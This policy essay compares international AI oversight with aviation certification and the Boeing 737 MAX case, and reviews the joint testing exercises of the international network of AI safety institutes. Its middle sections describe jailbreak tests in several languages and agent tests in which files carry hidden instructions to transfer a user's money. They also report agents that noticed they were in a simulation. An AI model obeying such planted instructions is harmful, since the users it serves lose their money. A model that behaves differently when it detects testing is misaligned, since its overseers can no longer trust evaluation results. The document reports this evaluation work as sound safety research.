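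Refusing entry puts pressure on a country whose airlines want to fly abroad, but it does little to enforce some other duties that aviation depends on. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention requires each country to ensure that all aircraft over its territory, and all aircraft on its register wherever they fly, obey the rules governing flight and manoeuvre. According to Caribbean Focus, Chunyu Ding, a senior legal official at ICAO, told a seminar that countries should define specific penalties for violations and develop procedures for enforcing them.

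In October 2026 ICAO reported that countries' enforcement of these rules is "inconsistent, and coordination is often lacking", and that this undermines aviation safety worldwide. According to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*, ICAO's Legal Committee proposed the first guidance document on Article 12 and a platform on which countries could notify one another of possible violations and find the official responsible. The committee also made clear that countries don't have to prosecute offenders, and can use administrative penalties, civil actions or education instead. ICAO's governing council still has to review the proposals. The work had already taken several years. By its 2025 assembly, ICAO had reviewed a survey of how countries apply Article 12 and begun to develop an online tool for exchanging information.

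The finding is a warning for the IAIO, because countries have had a duty to punish violations in flight for almost 80 years and still apply it unevenly. One likely reason is that a country rarely loses access to foreign airports for letting a pilot go unpunished. The finding is not evidence that the audits fail, since the audits and ratings cover the oversight of airlines rather than violations in flight.

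Some governments also object to other countries' penalties. For the same Legal Committee meeting, ICAO lists a paper from Russia, supported by Burkina Faso, North Korea, Iran and Nicaragua. Its title calls "unilateral coercive measures" in civil aviation incompatible with the Chicago Convention. A country that lost its trade in AI after failing an AI assessment would probably make a similar complaint.

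### Whether trade could replace landing rights

An airline that flies abroad has to land an aircraft and its crew in another country. The aircraft carries a registration mark, and the local authority can inspect it, detain it or refuse it permission to land. An AI model, by contrast, reaches foreign users over a network or as a downloaded file.

Blocking an online service is the closest AI equivalent to refusing an aircraft entry, and it can work. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later, after changing its privacy controls. Determined users can get around a block, but a company that wants to sell to banks, hospitals and ministries has good reason to comply. Blocking the developer's service achieves much less if the model is open-weight.

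The IAIO's import ban is hardest to apply when AI was used to make a product but is not part of it. A carmaker might buy brake software from a supplier whose programmers used a coding assistant, and that assistant might run on a model from an uncertified country. A customs officer could not tell this from the finished car. The timber trade has a similar problem, since certified and uncertified planks look alike. The Forest Stewardship Council therefore certifies each company that handles the wood, which creates a record from the forest to the shop. Trager and colleagues suggest that digital goods could have a similar record, and point to techniques for marking files and showing that nobody has altered them.

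Such a record could show where a model came from, but it would be much less useful for showing which model helped write a piece of software. A supplier that saves money by using an uncertified model has a reason to hide it. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expects that export-control rules will have to develop further before the scheme can work. A narrower ban, covering only AI that companies sell directly to users, would be easier to enforce and would also leave uncertified countries with less to lose.

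FATF may be a closer precedent than ICAO here, because money, like an AI model, can cross borders electronically. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, and banks elsewhere then treat business with them more cautiously. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures are stronger evidence of changes in countries' rules than of a fall in crime. FATF also benefits from the fact that most international payments pass through banks, which keep records and can refuse a transfer. An AI body would lack this advantage, because a downloaded model can pass from one computer to another without any such intermediary.

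Cloud companies could act as intermediaries for some AI. A developer that serves millions of people needs large data centres, and the IAIO's third licence would oblige the operators of those centres to turn away unlicensed developers. This would be a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, which takes a great deal of computing. It would do less to restrict the use of existing models, because running a model takes far less computing than training one, and many more companies and governments could do it on their own machines.

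Chips are the strongest substitute for landing rights. Trager and colleagues think computing may be easier to control internationally than algorithms or data, partly because a chip can't be in two countries at once. They also recommend exploring a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique number for each chip.

But the leverage from chips weakens over time. A country that loses its certificate keeps the chips it already has, whereas an airline that loses its landing rights has to stop flying the route. Training also gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, within reach of developers in many more countries. Chip controls could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability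 but would be unlikely to prevent it for long.

Politics weakens the leverage further. Thailand could expect better oversight to eventually reopen the American market. But under the IAIO, a country could pass every assessment and still receive no chips because the supplier considered it a strategic rival, so it would have less reason to spend money on meeting the standards.

Import bans must also comply with trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, but not as a disguised way to favour their own industry. If a ban were challenged, Trager and colleagues expect that a WTO panel would weigh how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade and whether a milder measure would work. They think bans that effectively reduce the risks would probably pass. Agreed international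 standards would help, since WTO rules favour technical regulations that follow them. The difficulty of tracing AI could weaken the legal case, because a ban that customs officers can't apply would contribute little to safety.

Even a lawful and enforceable ban would have little effect on the countries whose oversight matters most. According to figures in Trager and colleagues' paper, private investors put about $47 billion into AI in the United States in 2022 and $13 billion in China, with the United Kingdom third at about $4 billion. If the IAIO certified every country except the United States and China, it would still miss most of the companies that build frontier models.

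Certification gives leverage in aviation because large markets can refuse flights from small ones. Japan and the United States could do without new Thai flights far more easily than Thailand's airlines could do without new routes. With AI, the country imposing a ban would often be the more dependent one. If the United States failed its assessment, a government that banned American AI would deprive its own companies of tools they use every day. The IAIO proposal suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for leading nuclear states. This might persuade those countries to join, but it would also give them more influence over the standards they have to meet.

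The scheme has a better chance with countries that import many chips and want to host data centres. They depend on a few suppliers, much as Thailand's airlines depended on access to foreign airports. A supplier country could limit chip shipments to buyers whose government controls who uses the chips and checks that data centres are secure. It could start doing this before any international body exists, just as the FAA began rating countries seven years before ICAO's mandatory audits.

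## Joint testing by the international network

Countries can judge one another's oversight of AI only if their institutes' tests give the same result for the same model. The Network has worked on this since 2024. Its members have published three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same models to compare and improve their methods.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
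|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed: two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking ability | Agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| US role | Joint leader | Comments on the hacking results | None |

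### The pilot on Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released in July. Their technical staff met every week to compare results. They used three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 has questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer, to test whether the model makes up a reply. MMMLU tests general knowledge in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to separate the best models. The institutes used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

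The maths test shows that two institutes can get different scores for the same model. The US and Singapore institutes gave the model the same eight solved examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering. A program then compared its final answer with the correct one. The model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test and 89.9% in Singapore's.

To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the difference to two settings:

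- The limit on the length of a reply, which developers count in tokens (short chunks of text). If the limit is too low, the model may run out of space before it reaches its answer, and the program marks the problem wrong.
- Output parsing, which is how the program finds the final answer in the model's text. For example, a program that expects "18" might reject "18 dollars".

After the institutes corrected these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if Singapore ran them all, about 83 more answers now counted as correct. The UK's score was 94.8%, give or take 0.6 points, so a small gap remained.

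An error of this size could change the result of a safety test. If governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 92% on a dangerous skill, the US and UK institutes would have called for safeguards, but Singapore's would not have, because of a fault in its marking.

The institutes deliberately prepared the model differently for the reading test. The UK gave it basic instructions and no examples, while Singapore gave it basic instructions and four examples. The US wrote detailed instructions, refined them for this benchmark and had the model reason before answering. The model scored 73.3 with the UK's setup, 77.5 with Singapore's and 82.7 with the US's.

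These are F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In a reading test, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that the model included. If the reference answer is "Chicago Convention" and the model writes "1944 Chicago Convention", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100.

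The UK and US scores differed by more than nine points, and debugging could not close the gap because neither side had made a mistake. The UK's score is roughly what a casual user would get from the model, while the US score is roughly what a user would get after working on the instructions. Anyone comparing two scores therefore needs to know how much effort the testers put into elicitation for each.

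Only the US institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the solved examples were always in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to test other languages properly.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The Network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. The exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages, and whether an AI model can grade the replies as reliably as people can. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

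The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests to see whether a different computer set-up changed the results.

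A third AI model graded each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. People fluent in the language then graded the same replies, and the human grade counted if the two disagreed. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes concealed which model was which.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but scores stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable reply to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

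The AI grader's reliability varied by language. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the AI grader accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the reply because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because the detailed advice seemed to encourage the test.

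In Japanese and Telugu, the graders disagreed by about as much as the differences between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. If the institutes had used only the AI grader, they could have mistaken a grading error for a weakness in a model's safeguards, or missed a real weakness.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. Another prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese replies under Canadian law. The copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. In the Telugu tests, one model replied in English more than 75% of the time. The results are also somewhat uncertain because the institutes graded only one run per language and had few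 human graders, including only one for Telugu.

The UK led a separate set of tests on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, which has 40 hacking tasks, and on a French government benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and used the same testing software, Inspect, which the UK institute had built. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the results quicker to review than in the pilot. The members warned against using the results of either set of tests to judge whether a model was fit for release.

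### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which can do harm directly as well as give harmful advice. The Network published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). All members except the United States took part. Their main aim was again to improve their methods.

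Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could appear to send money or open files without any effect in the real world. There were three kinds of task:

- The user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
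- The user made a harmless request, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not follow the hidden instruction.
- The user made a harmless request that was unclear or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed, such as posting a set of tweets when one contained a password. The agent passed if it asked for clarification or did the task safely.

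Human graders passed the larger, closed-weight agent on about 46% of tasks and the smaller, open-weight agent on about 23%. Pass rates varied by language, from 33% to 57% for the larger agent and from 14% to 35% for the smaller one.

The smaller agent's 77% failure rate covers more than harmful actions, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Dangerous behaviour and incompetence both lower the overall pass rate, so an agent that became more capable could score better without becoming more careful. France's institute recommended looking at the pass rate for each kind of task separately.

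Grading agents was harder than grading chat replies, because the graders had to judge every step an agent took. The two AI models used as graders disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. Japan's institute found much larger differences within particular groups of tasks. In one set of 25 English tasks with hidden instructions, human graders passed an agent on 84% of the tasks, while an AI grader passed it on 28%. In a set of 25 harmless but risky tasks, human graders passed another agent on 28% and the AI grader passed it on 72%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so an AI grader may get the average roughly right while misjudging many individual tasks.

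Some agents also noticed that the situation wasn't real. One agent complied when asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, but described the task as a simulation. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so the institutes recommended making the tools more realistic.

For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on an easier benchmark, Intercode, which has 79 tasks. They began with identical settings and then changed one at a time. They found that:

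- rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect;
- raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one model less successful;
- doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes;
- both models solved about half of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, so a single attempt was a poor guide to ability.

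Seah and colleagues attribute the effect of temperature to Model E. UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, attributes it to Model F, apparently by mistake. UK AISI also warns that more capable models might make better use of a higher token limit. The test itself caused some failures. The models ran into bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers they worked on, in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A better model could have found a way round these bugs, but the scores may still understate what the models could do.

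Small differences between the institutes' programs had changed the results in the pilot, but in these tests, which used a shared set-up, several deliberate changes made little difference. The institutes tried only a few variations on two models, so prompts and tools may still be important. The results nevertheless support the decision to share testing software, which let the institutes change one setting and be fairly confident that any effect came from that change.

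### Which institutes took part

The institutes that led the exercises also ran most of the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the published roles of all ten members. Singapore and the UK led parts of all three exercises and ran models each time. Australia ran models in two, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs.

Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the multilingual exercise, its staff graded and analysed the models' replies in Kiswahili. For the agent exercise, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the grading method. Adan and colleagues argue that a country can contribute in this way without gaining the ability to test models on its own terms. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least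 one part of an exercise.

Low income can't be the whole explanation, since Canada was in a similar position. The reports also don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. But the division of work has a practical drawback. AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes that chose and set up the graders did not always have staff who could spot the errors.

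The US role shrank over the three exercises. Its institute helped lead the pilot but contributed only to the analysis of the hacking results in the second exercise. It took no part in the third, although the other members used a version of Cybench that the US centre had written. Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026.

### The American and British tests of unreleased models

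In late 2024 the US and UK institutes tested unreleased models together, but outside the Network's exercises. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October and OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December.

The institutes tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and compared the results with those of earlier models. They also tried to get around Claude's safeguards. They found o1 broadly similar to the earlier models, except that it solved some hacking challenges involving cryptography that the others had not.

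The institutes published their findings on Claude on 19 November and on o1 on 18 December. By then both models were on the market. The institutes described the results as preliminary and gave no verdict on whether either model should be released. There is no public evidence that these tests delayed or changed either release.

Each institute mostly ran its own tests, which complemented the other's. This covered more ground but did not show whether the two would get the same score on the same test. The Network's pilot checked that on a model that was already public. Nobody has yet published a test in which two institutes independently run the same evaluation on an unreleased model and compare their scores. Such a test would require both institutes to have access, and the UK's access came into dispute in 2026.

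### What the members agree on

Since the agent exercise, the Network has concentrated on writing down what its members have learned. In February 2026 UK AISI published eight points on which they agree:

1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they design or run it.
2. They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should match prompts and settings to that purpose.
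4. They should check quality during the design and again once they have results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should report each evaluation separately and describe the elicitation they used.
6. They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
7. They should give margins of error and design tests that reflect real use.
8. They should consider how a model's performance and safeguards vary between languages and cultures.

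These points are fairly uncontroversial, but the exercises had shown the consequences of neglecting some of them. Singapore found its marking fault by reading transcripts, and testing with translated prompts showed why results in English are not enough.

Members had not settled five questions, including how flexible report templates should be and whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which is a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm.

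UK AISI summarises the papers that members had published by July on the other three questions. On priorities, France's institute advises starting from the decision that the test will inform, and running light tests before deciding whether to test in more depth. On disclosure, Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get around safeguards. For whole AI systems, Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments, and measures that cover both the result and how the system reached it.

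*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, is more detailed. It explains when evaluators should use identical methods. They should always grade every model's answers in the same way. But to find the best each model can do, they may need different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. By this rule, all three reading scores from the pilot were legitimate, as long as nobody treated them as measurements of the same thing.

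The guide also warns against refining prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, since the prompts may then fit those questions without working as well on others. As a starting point, it suggests that evaluators explore with two to five questions, refine their prompts on about 70–80% of the benchmark and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score, without looking at those questions until they have finished refining.

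To help others check the results, evaluators should keep complete logs and record the model version, hosting company and all settings. They should start with small runs and investigate large differences from others' published scores. Such a comparison could have caught Singapore's error early, because Meta had reported 96.8% for the same model on GSM8K. Evaluators should also look for signs that a model has cheated, such as online searches for the answers, or has detected that it is being tested.

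The guide covers only existing automated tests, mainly tests of ability. It leaves out safeguards and agents, the main subjects of the two exercises in 2025. It also leaves out studies of whether a model helps people do a task better than they could without it, and the interpretation of results. Two institutes could follow the guide, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release.

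### Whether measurement has to come first

On the public record, no Network exercise has tested an unreleased frontier model, produced a shared verdict on a model's safety or changed a release. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already available when the institutes tested them. The agent exercise included one model with private weights, but nothing published about the exercise describes it as unreleased. The institutes also didn't disclose which scores belonged to which model in the multilingual exercise, and they withheld the models' names in the agent exercise, so a government or company deciding whether to buy one of these models could not have used the results. Vij and colleagues offer developers some general lessons, such as training and testing safeguards in more languages, but they don't report that any developer acted on them.

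There is a good argument for working on measurement first. If the three institutes had issued a joint verdict in November 2024 without comparing their code, a marking error could have affected it. Public models suit this kind of practice because institutes can share complete transcripts without revealing a company's secrets. Hiding the models' names also makes it easier for governments to take part without appearing to attack another country's company. The exercises led to shared software, translated test sets and better knowledge of when AI graders fail.

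This argument explains the early exercises better than the long gap since July 2025. The Network published three exercises in eight months and then, as far as Adan and colleagues could find, none in the next fifteen months. If a developer agreed, members could already run the same automated tests on an unreleased model without first solving every measurement problem, while they continue to work on methods for testing agents.

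Aviation offers some support for the Network's approach, because it shows that a technical body can be very useful without any power of its own. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe bring together engineers from industry and government to write detailed technical guidance. Together they wrote the guidance on aircraft software known in the United States as DO-178C. Neither organisation can approve an aircraft, but the FAA and EASA accept this guidance as a way to show that software meets their rules.

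But these committees write for regulators that already have the power to refuse approval. The US government issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, twenty years before ICAO, which sets common international standards, began work. Manufacturers follow the committees' guidance because it helps them get a certificate they need. Most AI developers and evaluators have no comparable reason to follow the Network's guide.

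The EU comes closest to providing one. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. If the AI Office used the Network's methods to check developers' evaluations, the methods would have much the same role as the committees' guidance has in aviation.

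## Relying on another country's safety tests

If two institutes would get the same result from the same test, one of them could accept the other's result instead of running the test itself. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades, because few countries have the engineers to examine every new airliner from scratch. But if the first regulator makes a mistake, other countries may accept the mistake along with the certificate, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

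### One certificate for many countries

The state of design is the country whose authority oversees the organisation that designed an aircraft. The FAA issues the type certificate for a Boeing jet, and EASA issues it for an Airbus on behalf of the EU. Other authorities then decide how much to recheck when they validate the certificate. An authority with few engineers may accept an American or European certificate almost automatically, while a larger one sends specialists to question the manufacturer.

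The United States and the EU set the amount of rechecking in a bilateral agreement, which has been in force since 2011. Its technical procedures provide for roughly three levels:

- For most minor changes to a design, the second authority accepts the first one's approval and issues nothing of its own.
- For some larger changes, it issues its own approval on the strength of the first one's, without a technical examination.
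- For new aircraft types and the most significant changes, its engineers examine selected parts of the design, such as novel features and points on which the two sets of rules differ.

Relying on another authority is reasonable if three conditions hold. The two countries' rules must require about the same level of safety. The first authority must be competent and independent, with enough specialists to understand the design and enough freedom to refuse a certificate that its own industry badly wants. The second authority must have access to the evidence so that it can check any concerns. American and European rules for airliners were already similar when Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, but the approval process failed because the FAA had limited capacity and because it and other authorities did not see all the evidence.

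### Two crashes with the same cause

The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

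The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA followed less than three weeks later. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports.

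In both cases a single faulty sensor reported too steep an angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer counteract it. Every 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. In a fact sheet on a bill to reform certification, the House Transportation Committee (2020) noted that this broke an FAA requirement and long-standing engineering principles.

The FAA asked an international panel to find out how such a design had passed certification. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, led the panel. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia, Singapore and the EU. They spent two weeks examining certification documents held by Boeing. Their findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

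Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During test flights, the company extended the software to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not update its safety assessment. It also assumed that pilots would correct the aircraft's trim after each false activation, and concluded that several activations were no worse than one. The crews in the accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

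The panel also questioned some of the arithmetic. In certain flight conditions, a failure of MCAS counted as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million (10⁻⁷). Boeing multiplied the failure's probability by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ was low enough (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷). The panel objected that the FAA guidance Boeing used gave the 10⁻³ figure for choosing flight tests, not for calculations like this one.

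Boeing had a warning that its assumptions about pilots were too optimistic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react to this kind of failure within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a simulator. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing was not required to share this result with the FAA or its customers, and did not.

### What the authorities knew

American law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's staff, who make findings on the FAA's behalf. Most aviation authorities do something similar, since manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new design best. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

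The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the 737 MAX certification plans to Boeing and handed over more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents on the MCAS software for its own review, but later delegated those too. Boeing described the software in pieces across several documents, which left out key details such as how far MCAS could move the tail. The draft pilots' manual described MCAS, but the final version did not. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand what the software did.

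The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It did not blame delegation itself. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA. These employees had to try to solve problems inside Boeing before taking them to the FAA's engineers. The House Transportation Committee was harsher. Its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) included "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" among the causes of the crashes.

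Foreign authorities had even less information. During its own validation, EASA recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and combined failures would affect the whole aircraft, but Boeing kept the document internal. Even if EASA had received it, the analysis might not have revealed the danger, because it covered only one worst-case combination of sensor failures and Boeing had not updated it after adding MCAS.

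After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew much more. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond if the tail moved by itself. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. While Boeing worked on new software, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to follow the instructions.

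Such instructions can fail. After a crash in 2005, the FAA required pilots of earlier 737s to put on oxygen masks if a particular warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later aboard an American airliner when the horn went off, and the crew did not put on their masks.

Other countries could not easily judge whether the FAA's response was adequate. Under ICAO's rules, authorities that take part in a foreign accident investigation may not reveal its findings without the consent of the country leading it. The panel pointed out that countries outside the investigation therefore depend on the state of design to act in their interest, even though that state weighs risks by its own standards. Even the panel had trouble getting information while the investigations were under way.

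### How countries stopped relying on the FAA

After the second crash, other authorities did not wait for the FAA.

| March 2019 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia ground their airlines' 737 MAX aircraft. The FAA tells other authorities that the aircraft is airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and then EASA suspend flights. The FAA sees no basis for a grounding. |
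| 13 March | Canada closes its airspace to the aircraft. The United States grounds it a few hours later. |

Close American allies stopped flights within two days of China's decision, which on its own might have looked political because China and the United States were in a trade dispute. The FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes were linked before it stopped flights, while the other countries wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe before they let flights continue. The FAA changed its mind after it received evidence from the crash site and better satellite data on the aircraft's path.

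EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself. It reviewed the entire flight control system, and both EASA and Transport Canada ran their own test flights, as AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* mentions. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. Canada and the EU followed in January 2021, and both added a procedure that let pilots silence a false stall warning. Passenger flights in China resumed only in January 2023.

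These separate checks kept the aircraft out of European and Canadian service for about two months longer than in the United States. That was a reasonable delay for a second opinion after two crashes, but such delays would be a heavy burden if every authority did the same for every new aircraft. The other authorities stayed in the system, though EASA examined later American designs, such as the Boeing 777X, more closely. They could adjust how much they relied on the FAA because each had the legal power to keep an aircraft out of its airspace, whatever the FAA decided.

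### The dispute over British access

The United States is in a position like that of a state of design because American companies build most of the leading closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. By May 2026 the US centre had new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The UK institute came closest to being a validating authority, since it also tested American models before their release, but developers gave it this access voluntarily.

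During 2026 the US government began to influence that choice. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that the government had to approve which organisations received early access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

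On 1 September Anthropic released its next model in two forms, described in its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in biology and hacking, and only vetted users can get it. The UK institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. Anthropic gave no reason at the time. It said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

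A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government made the request because the developers are American companies and because it wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

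The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, so the policy did not exclude the institute completely. According to Business Standard, the British government played down the request and stressed that it was working closely with Washington.

The American request had a reasonable purpose. When a model is very good at finding security flaws, any government has reason to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. The UK has the same reason to test early, but if a developer releases a model soon after the American review, British testers may have little or no time with it beforehand.

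In aviation, the state of design normally finishes its review first. But EASA could refuse to validate the 737 MAX until Boeing answered its questions, while the UK institute has no right to see an American model and no power to keep it off the British market.

The White House reversed its position within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the UK institute early access. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed the change in a speech in London. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. According to NDTV Profit, when Bloomberg asked him whether the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

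His caution is sensible because the American position changed twice in a few months without any change in the law, and it could change again with the next model. An aviation agreement can also end, but the two sides normally have to give notice, and existing certificates don't become invalid immediately.

### Whether others can rely on the US centre

If the United States tests models first, the quality of its testing matters to every country that uses those models. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. The government dismissed one director in April 2026 after only days in the job, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, is now acting director.

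By August 2026 the centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and members of Congress were asking why. The lack of published reports matters more to foreign governments than the size of the centre's budget. A small institute can still do a few tests well, but other governments can't rely on results they don't see. The centre may share some findings privately with close allies, which would help the UK much more than Kenya or Brazil.

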